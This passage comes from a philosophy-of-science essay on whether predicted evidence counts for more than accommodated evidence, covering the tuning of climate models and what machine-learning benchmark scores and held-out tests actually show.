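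The theory that predicted the fact is still ten times as probable as the version of Theory B that accommodated it, because the fact multiplied both probabilities by four. Theory B as a whole drops from 20% to 8%, because the fact rules out the other nine values. Worrall similarly holds that the fact doesn't support the general theory, but here the fact also makes that theory less probable.

Keynes and Howson have a good argument against strong predictivism, but it is much less clear that they refute the weak form. The caller in Maher's experiment gives no reasons and at first appears to be guessing. After 99 correct calls, we conclude that he has grounds we don't know about. A follower of Keynes can say that these grounds, not the timing of his calls, support the hundredth. A weak predictivist can agree, since she treats the successful calls only as a sign of those grounds. The two sides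 then differ mostly over whether to call this an advantage of prediction.

### An advantage for accommodation

Dellsén argues that accommodation is also a good sign, because accommodated data are more likely to be accurate, other things being equal. A scientist who has published a prediction has a motive to make the data agree with it, and may change or invent data, or deceive herself about what she sees. If she instead builds a hypothesis around existing data, she can get a good fit by adjusting the hypothesis, so she has no need to tamper with the data.

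Dellsén's examples include Gregor Mendel, whose laws of inheritance implied that yellow peas should outnumber green ones by three to one in the second generation. Mendel reported a ratio of 3.01 to 1. In 1936 the statistician R. A. Fisher concluded that someone had falsified the data from most of Mendel's experiments to match Mendel's expectations, though he suspected an assistant rather than Mendel. Dellsén also cites a 2009 analysis of surveys in which 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data and 14% said they knew colleagues who had.

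To work out what such doubts do to a hypothesis *H*, Dellsén uses a rule from Richard Jeffrey for uncertain evidence. If *q* is our confidence that the reported data *D* are accurate, then

new P(*H*) = P(*H* | *D*) × *q* + P(*H* | not *D*) × (1 − *q*).

Suppose *H* has a probability of 80% if the data are accurate and 30% if they are not. The probability of *H* is then 79% with 98% confidence in accommodated data, and 75% with 90% confidence in predicted data. These figures are invented, but the direction of the difference is the same whenever *H* is more probable with accurate data and only the confidence, *q*, differs between the two cases.

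Dellsén accepts that prediction may have advantages of the kinds Maher and Lange describe. He thinks that in most cases prediction and accommodation each have some advantage, with no obvious way to tell which is larger, and he doesn't claim that accommodation is better overall. The advantage of accommodation practically disappears for someone who gathered the data herself, and it shrinks when other researchers could easily check the data.

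Dellsén's argument also fits old data better than accommodated data. Le Verrier could not have altered his figures for Mercury to suit general relativity, because Einstein had not yet invented it. General relativity predicted those figures by Dellsén's own definition, yet they were as safe from this kind of tampering as any accommodated data. Recording data before there is a hypothesis to favour is what protects them. A benchmark published before a developer trained its model may have leaked into the training data, but the developer could not have chosen the questions to suit the model. If the developer writes a new benchmark after training, the questions can't have leaked, but the developer can choose ones that suit the model.

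Dellsén's sign is of little use to someone who gathered the data herself, and Hitchcock and Sober's is of no use to someone who can score both curves. Douglas and Magnus point out that working scientists never have perfect knowledge, because they rarely have a fully worked-out theory and can't see everything that follows from it. A theory's history matters most to people who cannot inspect the theory well enough to judge it directly. A developer can print out every weight in its network, but nobody can reliably tell from billions of numbers whether the network has learned a rule or stored the answers. Outsiders often cannot even see the weights, and have to judge the model by its scores and what the developer tells them about its training.

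## Does tuning a climate model to past temperatures use up those temperatures as evidence?

A climate model, like a neural network, is too complicated to judge by reading through it. It divides the atmosphere and ocean into grid cells and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. Clouds and many other processes are too small for the grid or too poorly understood to calculate directly, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas whose parameters are uncertain. One parameter sets how quickly the rising air in a shallow cloud mixes with the air around it.

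Modellers are also unsure how strongly some outside influences, such as aerosols, act on the climate. Aerosols are small particles, many of them from industry, that reflect sunlight and change the properties of clouds. They cool the Earth overall, but nobody knows exactly by how much. Climate scientists express the effect as a forcing, a change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. They commonly pick the value for the aerosol forcing that makes a model best match past temperatures.

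According to the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2016), in *Tuning in to climate models*, almost every modelling group adjusts uncertain parameters, usually for clouds, until the energy entering the top of the atmosphere balances the energy leaving it. Tuning to the warming of the past century is more controversial, because people also cite a match with that warming as a reason to trust a model. In the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, Randall and Wood wrote that when modellers tune a model to reproduce an observation, the match "cannot be used to build confidence in that model". The philosophers Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, quote this as a widespread view among climate scientists and argue that it is far from obviously true.

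### One set of data for tuning and testing

Steele and Werndl treat a base model as a family of instances, one for each setting of its free parameters. Tuning means comparing these instances with the data. In a smaller version of their example, a scientist measures a quantity at times *t* = 1, 2 and 3 and gets 2.1, 3.9 and 6.2. Each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. One base model is the line *mt*, where *m* is 1, 2 or 3, and the other is the curve *nt*², where *n* is 0.5, 1 or 1.5. Before seeing the data, the scientist considers the three instances of each base model equally probable.

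The likelihood of an instance is the probability of the data if that instance is true. It equals a constant, the same for every instance, times e^(−*S*/2), where *S* is the sum of squared distances, as in the Akaike example.

| Instance | *S* | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Line, *m* = 1 | 15.06 | 0.0005 |
| Line, *m* = 2 | 0.06 | 0.970 |
| Line, *m* = 3 | 13.06 | 0.0015 |
| Curve, *n* = 0.5 | 9.06 | 0.011 |
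| Curve, *n* = 1 | 9.06 | 0.011 |
| Curve, *n* = 1.5 | 58.06 | less than 0.000001 |

The data strongly favour *m* = 2 over the other two lines. Steele and Werndl call this "double-counting I", because the same measurements set the parameter and support the resulting instance over others in its family. They don't expect anyone to object to it. Worrall's physicist double-counts in the same way when she uses the fringes to find the wavelength of sodium light.

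In double-counting II, the data used for tuning also favour one base model over another, which Worrall's rule seems to forbid. A base model's likelihood is the average of its instances' likelihoods, weighted by each instance's probability before the data. This average is about 0.324 for the line and 0.007 for the curve, so the measurements that fix *m* = 2 also favour the line by 45 to 1. If the scientist initially thought the two equally probable, she should now give the line a probability of about 98%. The tuning and the comparison both follow from one set of likelihoods, so she has not applied the data twice.

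A base model can be better supported because its instances fit better on average, as the line's do, or because the instances that fit were more plausible beforehand. Suppose that, on physical grounds, *m* = 2 had a probability of only 5% beforehand, with the rest split equally between the other two lines. The line's average fit would then be about 0.05, and the line would be favored over the curve by only 7 to 1.

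Averaging also penalizes a model that can fit anything. A lookup table, for example, follows no rule and lists a whole number from 1 to 10 for each of the three times. There are 1,000 such tables, and the best one, with the entries 2, 4 and 6, fits exactly as well as the line with *m* = 2. But most of the tables fit badly, so their average is 0.015, which favors the line by 22 to 1. The tables would have had nearly the same average for almost any measurements well inside their range, which is why the best table's fit is such weak evidence for the tables. A fourth measurement of 8.1 at *t* = 4 would raise the ratio in the line's favor to about 86 to 1. The scientist did not use that measurement to choose *m* = 2, but the calculation treats it the same way as the other three.

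Worrall says that in such cases the scientist needs only some of the data to set the parameters and the rest provide the confirmation, so no measurement counts twice. Steele and Werndl reply that splitting the data can throw away information about the parameters. In the example, the first measurement gives *m* = 2 a probability of only 45% among the lines. The second raises it to 86% and the third to 99.8%, so there is no point at which tuning stops and testing begins.

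Steele and Werndl (2016) accept in *Model-Selection Theory* that tuning can stop if neither the models nor the measurements contain any error. An exact measurement of 2 at *t* = 1 would fix *m* = 2 and leave the later measurements as pure tests. With suitably even starting probabilities, only those later measurements would then support one base model over another, as Worrall says. They suggest that his rule may have come from cases like this. But climate models always contain some error, so his division of the data does not apply to them.

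### Double-counting in climate research

Steele and Werndl argue that climate scientists already practise double-counting II. In 2002 Harvey and Kaufmann compared two groups of fairly simple climate models with temperature records. One group included both human and natural influences on the climate, and the other only human ones. They tried aerosol forcings from 0 to −3 watts per square metre and climate sensitivities (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) from 1 to 5 degrees. The model instance that fitted best, and all those that were not significantly worse, included natural influences and had an aerosol forcing between 0 and −1.5 watts per square metre. The same temperatures therefore narrowed down the aerosol forcing and favoured the models with natural influences.

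How strongly they favoured those models is less clear, because the average depends on all the instances, including those that fit badly. Suppose the best instances make the data nine times as probable as the others do, a ratio Steele and Werndl use as an illustration, but make up only a tenth of the instances with natural influences. If the remaining instances fit equally badly in both groups, the data favour natural influences by just 1.8 to 1.

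Data used for tuning do not always support one base model over another. Knutti and colleagues tuned one model in 2002 and another in 2003, and both fitted the data equally well with the same likely range of aerosol forcing, about −1.5 to 0.2. Steele and Werndl conclude that the data favoured neither model. If the 2002 model had fitted the data only with a forcing between −2.7 and −1, the data would have counted against it, because physical estimates centred on −1 made such strong cooling less plausible.

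### Hypothesis tests and cross-validation

These calculations require a starting probability for every instance, and many scientists prefer methods that do without one. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*, examine several of them, beginning with ordinary hypothesis testing. Their case is a 2007 study by Stone and colleagues of global temperatures from 1940 to 2005. The researchers already knew the pattern of temperature change that each of four influences would cause: greenhouse gases, sulphate pollution, volcanic eruptions and the Sun. They did not know how strong each response was, so they fitted

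observed temperature = *b*₁*T*₁ + *b*₂*T*₂ + *b*₃*T*₃ + *b*₄*T*₄ + error,

where each *T* is one of the patterns and each *b* its strength. The 95% confidence intervals for greenhouse gases, sulphates and volcanoes did not include zero, and the researchers concluded that a model needs all three. The temperatures that set the strengths therefore also ruled out the models that left one of these influences out. The method does have a blind spot, because it assumes that some version of the full equation is true and so cannot produce evidence against it.

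Cross-validation comes closer to the idea behind use-novelty. The scientist sets one measurement aside, fits each base model to the rest and predicts the missing measurement. She repeats this for every measurement and compares the average errors. With the three measurements above, the line misses by 0.13 on average and the curve by 2.1. The lookup table makes no prediction, because its entries for two of the times give no information about the third. A random guess between 1 and 10 would miss by about 3.0.

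This changes the order of the losing models. The Bayesian average favoured the table over the curve by about two to one, because a few of the tables fit the three measurements very well. Cross-validation puts the table last because it scores models only on measurements that the fit did not use. *Model-Selection Theory* gives a similar example with six data points, where adding a variable slightly improves a model's fit but raises its average error on the omitted points from 13.8 to 19.0.

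Cross-validation still uses all the data for both fitting and testing. Each measurement is used in turn as the test, and once the scientist has chosen the line, she refits it to all three measurements. Steele and Werndl conclude that the method supports the part of the common intuition that gives novel data a special role, but not the part that forbids double-counting. They admit that a follower of Worrall could argue that cross-validation supports Worrall's view, since the final refit doesn't affect which base model is chosen.

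The Akaike score gives a similar result without setting any data aside. Steele and Werndl interpret its penalty as a correction for having already used the data. As the number of data points grows, the score's estimates approach those of cross-validation. Steele and Werndl take all this as a reason to revise the blanket rule, but they don't say which method should replace it.

### Other reasons for doubt

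Both cross-validation and the Akaike score assume that past and future data come independently from one unchanging source. This assumption may fail for the climate as greenhouse gases build up. Stainforth and colleagues argued in 2007 that the future climate will be in a state nobody has observed, so no past data can be used to tune or confirm a forecasting model. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the scientist's hypotheses concern only what happens after *t* = 10, and that each allows the same range of earlier behaviour. The measurements at *t* = 1, 2 and 3 would then be equally probable whichever hypothesis was true, so they could not be used to tune or support any of the hypotheses. Other climate scientists think past temperatures tell us something about future ones.

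Another doubt concerns models that nobody has thought of. The ratio of 45 to 1 compares the line with the curve, and both may be wrong. To work out how well the data support the line against every alternative, the scientist would need to know how probable the data are under hypotheses she cannot state. Climate scientists have a specific reason to worry about this, because their models simulate changes in temperature much better than the temperatures themselves, which they get wrong by several degrees in many regions. Many also suspect that the models leave out processes that will matter later. Steele and Werndl conclude that if this uncertainty is severe, scientists can use the data to rank the known models but not to raise their overall confidence in any of them.

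The data may also have influenced the starting probabilities. Steele and Werndl imagine a detective who suspects a rich visitor because of an earring and some strands of hair found at a murder scene. He can't cite the earring and the hair again as further evidence against her. The same mistake in the worked example would turn odds of 45 to 1 into about 2,000 to 1. Climate modellers risk this mistake when they consider only base models they already know fit the record fairly well. Steele and Werndl's remedy, like Howson's, is to start from the probabilities somebody would have assigned without knowing the record.

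They insist that keeping separate data for testing solves none of these problems. They are right about the relevance of the past and about unknown models, since a second set of past temperatures would have the same problems as the first. But separate data would help with the starting probabilities. It is very hard to judge how plausible a formula for clouds would have seemed to someone who had never seen a temperature record, and nobody has to make that judgment when testing a model against a measurement that arrived after the modellers had finished.

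In *Model Tuning and Predictivism*, Frisch (2014) argues against Steele and Werndl and also against the climate scientists they criticize. He defends weak predictivism and counts model tuning among the cases where prediction has an advantage. In another talk, *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning* (Frisch 2014), he explains that predictive success can be evidence that a model has good features that are otherwise difficult to detect. For example, a model may match past temperatures because it represents clouds well, or because an error in its clouds cancels an error in its aerosols. Tuning can produce the match in either case, but a model with cancelling errors is less likely to match data it wasn't tuned to.

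Frisch also gives his view a Bayesian form, so he and Steele and Werndl need not disagree about the rules of probability. Steele and Werndl's calculation requires someone to list the instances of a base model, run each one and average the results, which is easy for three lines but not for a full climate model. *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) reports that just bringing a new version into a steady state takes weeks to months. Modellers usually have one tuned version that fits and only a rough idea of how many others would have fitted too. Frisch's advice is more useful to modellers in that position than a calculation they cannot complete.

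### A model tuned to the observed warming

Mauritsen and Roeckner describe how they and their colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology deliberately tuned a model to past warming. In 2013, after correcting programming errors in the atmospheric part of their climate model, they found that the new version had a climate sensitivity of about 7 degrees, twice that of its predecessor. As the model warmed, its low tropical clouds, which reflect sunlight, rapidly disappeared. The predecessor had already warmed more than the Earth did in the twentieth century, so the new version was bound to do worse.

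The group decided to improve the match by lowering the sensitivity to about 3 degrees. The usual way of measuring sensitivity was too slow for repeated adjustments, so they used a test they could run overnight. They simulated the atmosphere on its own for about ten years, with and without an extra 4 degrees at the sea surface, and compared the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere. The most effective change was to make shallow clouds mix faster with the surrounding air, which left more moisture at heights where other clouds could form. At one stage the sensitivity rose again to nearly 5 degrees, and a later version had sea ice that was too thin and too little rain on tropical land. The final model has a sensitivity of about 2.8 degrees, and on average its simulations follow the observed long-term warming very closely.

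On Randall and Wood's view, this match should not increase anyone's confidence in the model. Mauritsen and Roeckner themselves write that a model's match with past warming isn't a purely empirical result, because modellers know the desired answer in advance. If the Earth had warmed much more, the group could have left the model's sensitivity higher. The match in total warming is therefore also a weak test of the model's physics by Mayo's standard, because the group would probably have achieved it even if the model's cloud physics was wrong.

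The temperatures are still evidence about the setting. Mauritsen and Roeckner used a much simpler model of the climate system's upper and deep layers to estimate that a sensitivity of 7 degrees would have produced about half a degree more warming than observed. Given the rest of the model, the record clearly supports the tuned version over the 7-degree one. Using the record this way is double-counting I.

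It is harder to tell whether the record supports this kind of model over its rivals, because strong aerosol cooling can compensate for a high sensitivity. Mauritsen and Roeckner give an approximate formula for the warming so far, which amounts to

*T* ≈ *F*/(*L* + *U*).

Here *F* is the total forcing, *L* is the additional energy the Earth loses to space per degree of warming, and *U* is the heat going into the deep ocean, which is 0.96 watts per square metre per degree with their values. Lowering *L* from 1.65 to 0.85 raises the sensitivity to 7 degrees but the warming so far by only 44%. A total forcing about 31% smaller would cancel that increase, so total warming alone is poor evidence for choosing between a moderate sensitivity with weak aerosol cooling and a high sensitivity with strong cooling.

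The timing of the warming is better evidence than the total amount. When Mauritsen and Roeckner increased the peak aerosol cooling in the 7-degree case from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square metre, the overall warming was about right, but temperatures from the 1960s to the early 2000s were too low. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and changed little afterwards, while the forcing from greenhouse gases continued to rise, so the two could not cancel in every decade. This is a real case of double-counting II, because the temperature record both guided the tuning and counts against a rival explanation of the total warming. It can do both because it contains more information than the tuning used.

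That evidence is limited because it comes from the simpler model and because other explanations remain possible. Mauritsen and Roeckner point out that the geographical pattern of warming could also have held temperatures down so far, even if sensitivity is no lower, and that the timing of the warming would still fit. They call a reasonable match with the past a necessary but insufficient test for projections. Aerosol cooling is unlikely to keep growing, so two models that give similar temperatures for the twentieth century because their errors cancel may project different ones for the twenty-first.

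Other groups may not have tuned in this way. In 2016 an article in *Science* claimed that nearly every model had been calibrated precisely to twentieth-century climate records. Schmidt replied that in the fifth round of an international comparison of climate models, the simulated warming from 1900 to 1999 varied from 0.25 to 1.17°C, which is too wide a range for precise tuning. He is right, but the range doesn't rule out looser selection. Mauritsen and Roeckner note that fewer models in earlier comparisons had very high climate sensitivities than they would expect from chance variation. Modellers may have discarded high-sensitivity versions, though the evidence for this is only anecdotal.

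A survey of 23 modelling centres found that 35% treated twentieth-century warming as an important target and 30% did not consider it during development. Schmidt, citing the same survey, says about half the groups leave changes over time out of their tuning so they can later test the model on them. A good match with past warming is therefore stronger evidence for some models than for others, even when the simulated temperatures are identical. Researchers sometimes give more weight to the models that match observations best, and Schmidt argues that they need to know whether the match came from tuning or from the basic physics.

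## Does a benchmark score show fit to the data or a general ability?

Machine-learning developers hold back a test set for much the same reason that some climate modellers leave past warming out of their tuning. A good score on the test set supports some claims much better than others, but developers often cite one score for several claims.

Take the model that answers 90% of 500 mathematics questions correctly. The narrowest claim about it, the item claim, is that it gets 90% of these questions right. The source claim is that it would do about as well on new questions from the same source. The ability claim is that it can do mathematics of this kind, whoever writes the questions.

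The item claim, that a model answers these particular questions correctly, requires only a correct answer key and accurate marking. For some purposes, this claim is enough. For example, a company whose customers always ask the same 500 questions doesn't need to know whether its model works out the answers or has stored them.

The source claim requires enough questions that are new to the model. The ability claim needs further evidence, because a test measures an ability indirectly. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) distinguishes a construct, such as a student's mathematical ability, from the procedure for measuring it, such as an exam. Suppose the 500 questions are multiple-choice, their writers tended to make the right option the longest, and a model has learned to use this pattern. The source claim is then true, because the model will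 do well on any number of new questions by the same writers, but the ability claim is false, because the model will do badly on somebody else's exam.

### What an untouched test set guarantees

Suppose the developer finishes the model first, then draws *n* questions independently from the source and marks the model's answers once. Let *p* be the model's accuracy over the whole source and *s* its score on the test. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

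P(|*s* − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²).

To find the margin of error at 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε, which gives √(ln 40 / (2*n*)). With 10,000 questions this is 0.0136, so the accuracy over the whole source is within about 1.4 percentage points of the score. With 500 questions the margin is 6.1 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

The formula contains nothing about the model, which may have ten weights or a trillion. However, the proof in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) requires the network to be fixed before the questions are drawn, so that each question is an independent trial with the same chance of a right answer. If the developer used the questions to set the weights, the network depends on which questions were drawn, and the proof no longer applies. A model that has memorized 450 answers can score 90%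 on the test and 10% on other questions from the same source.

An untouched test is also severe in Mayo's sense. If the model's accuracy over the source were 80% or less, it would have at most an e^(−10) chance, or about 1 in 22,000, of scoring 90% or more on 500 new questions. The claim that its accuracy is above 80% therefore passes with severity above 0.9999.

Hoeffding's inequality gives too wide a margin of error for very high scores. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that the bound is extremely loose when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. If a model scores 99% on 10,000 questions, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of 1.4 points, while the usual approximation for proportions gives about 0.2.

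In other cases the margin is too narrow, because the questions aren't independent. Suppose a reading test has 1,000 passages with ten questions on each, and a model that understands a passage answers all ten correctly. The test then has 10,000 questions but only 1,000 independent trials, so the margin is 4.3 points.

It can also be unclear what the source is. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) notes that nobody can directly test the assumption that the items are independent draws from one distribution. When a small team writes 500 questions, the source is the imaginary set of all the questions the team might have written. A second batch from the same team a year later might be different.

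The guarantee covers one evaluation of a finished model, and repeated use of the same questions weakens it. Even without such reuse, it supports only the source claim. The model that picks the longest option has an accuracy of about 90% on questions from its source, and a test with a million questions would confirm this without showing that the model picks answers by length.

### Why the number of weights is a poor guide

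The Akaike score needs more data than developers have for many large networks. A more basic problem is that it subtracts the number of parameters, which reflects what a model could fit rather than what it has learned.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates this with polynomials. Wilson fits a fifteenth-degree polynomial to data but adds a penalty that grows with the power of *x*, so that the fit uses high powers only where the data require them. If the data lie on a straight line, the result is close to a straight line, although the model has 16 parameters. In his three test problems, this polynomial predicted new data as well as or better than both a plain quadratic and an unpenalized fifteenth-degree polynomial, whatever the amount of data. The Akaike score would subtract the same 16 points for complexity from the fifteenth-degree polynomial with or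 without Wilson's penalty.

Wilson argues that large neural networks behave in a similar way. They can fit almost anything, but of the many settings of the weights that fit the data, training tends to find relatively simple ones. A better measure of a network's complexity is therefore how far it can be compressed. Suppose someone fixes a code for describing networks before seeing the data, and that the trained network takes *C* bits in this code. With *n* independent training examples, the following holds with 95% confidence:

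error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √[(*C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln 20) / 2*n*].

Two hypothetical networks have the same number of weights, and each has been trained to answer a million yes-or-no questions without error. The first learned a rule and compresses to 10,000 bits, so its error rate on new questions is at most 5.9%. The second memorized arbitrary answers. Describing a million of these takes about a million bits, so the bound on its error rate is 59%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

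The training examples here both set the weights and support a claim about new cases. This is double-counting, but it is sound, as in Schurz's example of ten points on a straight line. The code for naming networks has to be fixed in advance because otherwise someone could choose a code that gives the memorizing network a very short name.

Studies of double descent also provide evidence against using the raw number of parameters to measure a model's complexity. In some experiments, a model's error on new cases falls, rises and then falls again as researchers add parameters. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) examines this pattern in decision trees, boosting and a form of linear regression. It plots the error against an estimate of how many parameters each model effectively uses on new inputs, and finds the familiar U-shaped curve with no second fall. For neural networks, *Rethinking Parameter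 Counting in Deep Models* (2020) reports that a related measure, effective dimensionality, tracks performance on new cases among networks that fit their training data almost perfectly.

According to Wilson, researchers have obtained informative compression-based bounds for models with billions of parameters. But these bounds don't help much with a benchmark score, because a bound for a language model concerns its average performance on text like its training text, and 500 mathematics questions would be a minute part of that text. Developers still need to test the model on questions it hasn't seen.

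### Are correct answers to unseen questions predictions?

Michele Pizzochero and Emanuele Ratti argue in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* that even a correct answer to an unseen question is usually an accommodation. They start from White's idea that a scientist selects a theory, as if from a library shelf, rather than moulding it. Training likewise selects one setting of the weights from all those the architecture allows. They also replace the truth of the evidence with the correctness of an output, judged by a standard independent of the model. A correct output *y* for an input *x* is then an accommodation if training selected the model to give *y* for that *x*, and otherwise a prediction.

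Pizzochero and Ratti deny that a correct answer on an unseen input is a prediction, though by this definition it seems to be one. They illustrate their reasons with a small network they trained to detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Its inputs are small patches cut from images of stained tissue, and according to pathologists, half of the patches show a metastasis. The patches come from ten slides from each of two Dutch hospitals, which prepared and stained their slides differently.

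They trained the network on up to 32,000 patches from one hospital, the Radboud University Medical Center, and repeated the training five times with different random choices. They measured its success by the AUC, the probability that the network gives a random metastatic patch a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The average AUC was 0.98 on two slides held back from the training hospital and 0.94 on all 34,904 patches from the other hospital.

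Pizzochero and Ratti hold that training selects a model on patterns, not on individual inputs. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they define a pattern as any regularity that allows a shorter description of the data than listing every pixel. In the ideal case, a held-out patch from the training hospital contains only patterns that also occur in the training patches, including the hospital's way of staining. They therefore call a correct answer on it a pure accommodation, although the network never saw the patch. A patch from the other hospital shares the patterns of metastasis but is stained differently, so a correct answer is partly accommodation and partly prediction. A pure prediction would need an input that shared no patterns with the training data, and a correct answer on it would be luck.

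To place an output between these extremes, they define a prediction score. The last layer before the network's verdict turns each patch into a list of 512 numbers, which they rescale to a vector of length 1. If *D* is the average distance from a new patch's vector to those of its *k* nearest training patches, then

*S* = *D*/√2.

None of the 512 numbers is negative, so the angle between two vectors is at most 90 degrees and the distance between them is at most √2. *S* therefore runs from 0, for a patch that the network represents identically to its nearest training patches, to 1, for a patch that shares no features with them.

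With *k* = 10, the correctly classified patches from the second hospital had a median score of 0.11, or an angle of about 9 degrees. Nine in ten scored below 0.21, and the highest score was 0.36. Misclassified patches had a median score of 0.19. Among correct answers, the network was less confident about those with higher scores. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that most correct outputs lean strongly towards accommodation, and that the network tends to fail where an output would be more like a prediction.

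They repeated the measurement on ESM-2, Meta's 650-million-weight network for filling in missing amino acids in proteins. Its training data date from 2021 or earlier. They randomly chose 300 proteins added to a curated database in 2026, hid 15% of the amino acids in each and had the model predict them. The full training set was too large to process, so they measured distances to a sample of 10,000 older sequences. With *k* = 10 again, the 5,583 correct answers had a median score of 0.17 and a maximum of 0.43. They acknowledge that most new entries in the database are related to older ones.

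If predictivism applied everywhere, machine-learning models could only ever have weak support. Pizzochero and Ratti reject this and conclude that such models can have strong support without pure predictions. In their view, a model is confirmed by success under distribution shift, meaning success on cases from a different source than the training data. A network that relied on one hospital's staining would still do well on that hospital's held-out slides, but would probably fail at the second hospital. The score of 0.94 at the second hospital is therefore evidence that the network responds to features of the tissue itself, while the 0.98 on the held-out slides is not.

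### Memorized, unseen and shifted cases

Pizzochero and Ratti are right about what the two results show about staining. But they classify both results as pure accommodation, which overlooks that a held-out test is also meant to rule out memorization. A network that had stored its training patches and guessed at everything else would have an AUC of 1 on those patches and about 0.5 on held-out ones. The held-out AUC of 0.98 rules out such a network, which a perfect result on the training patches could not do.

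The problem is the assumption that training selects on patterns. Large networks can also fit randomly assigned labels, as Wilson notes, and such labels contain no pattern to select on. Testing a network on cases it hasn't seen shows whether it has learned patterns or stored cases. Pizzochero and Ratti must know the outcome of this test before they can classify its results as accommodations.

Pizzochero and Ratti's criterion would also reclassify a standard example of prediction. Hitchcock and Sober's Penny Predictor fits a curve to some of the data and correctly predicts the rest, which come from the same source. If she simply used the best-fitting straight line, her predictions would be accommodations by this criterion, though they are still good evidence that she did not overfit. Pizzochero and Ratti exempt theories such as general relativity, because principles that don't come from the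 data also guided Einstein's choice, but Penny has no such principles for choosing her straight line.

A weak predictivist can keep both contrasts. Success on unseen cases from the same source is a sign that the model hasn't merely memorized, which supports the source claim. If the model succeeds on cases from another source, that is a sign that it doesn't depend on the peculiarities of the first, which helps to support the ability claim. Pizzochero and Ratti note that weak predictivism avoids their dilemma.

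Their prediction score has a different problem because it measures distance in the network's own representation, and training removes from that representation whatever doesn't help classify patches. If a perfect detector represented every metastatic patch as one point and every healthy patch as another, every patch from any hospital would score 0, however strange its staining, and all the detector's successes would count as pure accommodation. A low score may therefore mean either that the new patches resemble the old ones or that the network's representation leaves out their differences.

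This seems to matter in Pizzochero and Ratti's own results. As *k* rises from 1 to 1,000, the median score of correct outputs goes from 0.10 to 0.18 for held-out patches from the training hospital, and from 0.10 to 0.19 for patches from the other hospital. Pizzochero and Ratti take this similarity as further support for their view that the second group is mostly accommodation. But they also hold that the second group contains patterns the first lacks, and these patterns hardly affect the score.

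The link between high scores and low confidence also comes partly from how the two are calculated. The network calculates its confidence directly from the same 512 numbers, and patches that lie between the two classes of training patch are both far from their neighbours and close to the dividing line. The scale is less reliable for ESM-2, because its internal numbers can be negative, so two proteins could in principle lie more than √2 apart. Each protein also gets a single average representation, so an easy gap and a hard one in the same protein receive the same score. The low scores would be easier to interpret alongside those of an obviously unfamiliar input, such as a protein with its amino acids shuffled.

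The case for testing on a different source does not depend on the score, so none of this undermines it. But the experiment is small. Patches from one slide resemble each other, so the thousands of held-out patches from two slides amount to far fewer independent cases. Success on ten slides from a second Dutch hospital is only modest evidence about hospitals in general.

Developers can sometimes choose which kind of test to run on the same data. Hardt and Recht describe how NIST, the American standards institute, collected handwritten digits from about 2,000 Census Bureau employees for training and from 500 high-school students for testing. The researchers who turned these into the MNIST benchmark mixed the two sets before dividing the digits again. The original division tested whether a model trained on the employees' handwriting could read the students'. In MNIST, the training and test digits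 came from the same mixture, so a good score supported only the source claim.

### The assumptions between a score and an ability

Freiesleben and Zezulka compare benchmarks to psychological tests, where researchers have long had to justify the step from a score to a trait such as intelligence. They argue that a score alone supports very little, and that any larger conclusion requires further assumptions. They ask researchers to state the conclusion they want to draw, list the assumptions it requires, collect evidence for and against each, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

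One of Freiesleben and Zezulka's cases is ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many researchers concluded that models had become better at recognizing images in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the argument for that conclusion into three steps.

They call the first step generalization, from the test images to new images of the same kind. It requires the conditions behind Hoeffding's inequality, which ImageNet did not fully meet because researchers had adapted their models to the same test images for years. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected a new set of images by the original procedure, and models did about 11% to 14% worse on it. But the models' ranking stayed the same, and the newer, more accurate models lost less accuracy than the older ones. Recht and colleagues therefore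 attributed the drop mainly to small differences in how they had collected the images. If they are right, even a careful attempt to sample the same source again produced a noticeably different set of images.

The evidence is mixed for the next step, extrapolation from ImageNet to other sets of images and other ways of scoring. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet models on other collections and found almost the same ranking as on ImageNet. Other researchers built a collection called ImageNot to be as different from ImageNet as possible. When they retrained six well-known kinds of model on it, each improved on its predecessors by a similar amount as on ImageNet. However, error rates varied greatly between collections, and small distortions of the images made performance much worse.

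The last step, conceptualization, goes from performance on such collections to image recognition as people understand it. More test results can't settle this, because the question is whether the collections and the scoring rule capture the task. Each ImageNet photograph has one official label, though about 20% of the photographs have several plausible ones. To allow for this, the rule counts an answer as correct if the official label is among the model's five guesses. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" therefore count as correct, while two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier and two objects in the street count as wrong, even if the objects are really there.

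Claims that machines had overtaken people on ImageNet show how a benchmark score can mislead about general ability. In 2015 researchers announced the first model to surpass human performance, which they took to be an error rate of 5.1%. Hardt and Recht explain that this figure came from one person who had practised on 500 images, and that a second person had an error rate of 12%. A later and more careful study found that only models from 2020 matched the best human labeller. Many of the human errors came from the 118 dog breeds among the categories, and without the dogs the best labeller's error rate fell below 1.3%, so the 2015 comparison had largely measured knowledge of dog breeds.

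Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are good evidence about which models are better at classifying images, but poor evidence about how often any of them will be right on other images. This conclusion is a sensible compromise for tracking progress in a field, but it is less useful to someone who wants to rely on a particular model, because the best of ten models may still be too unreliable for the job.

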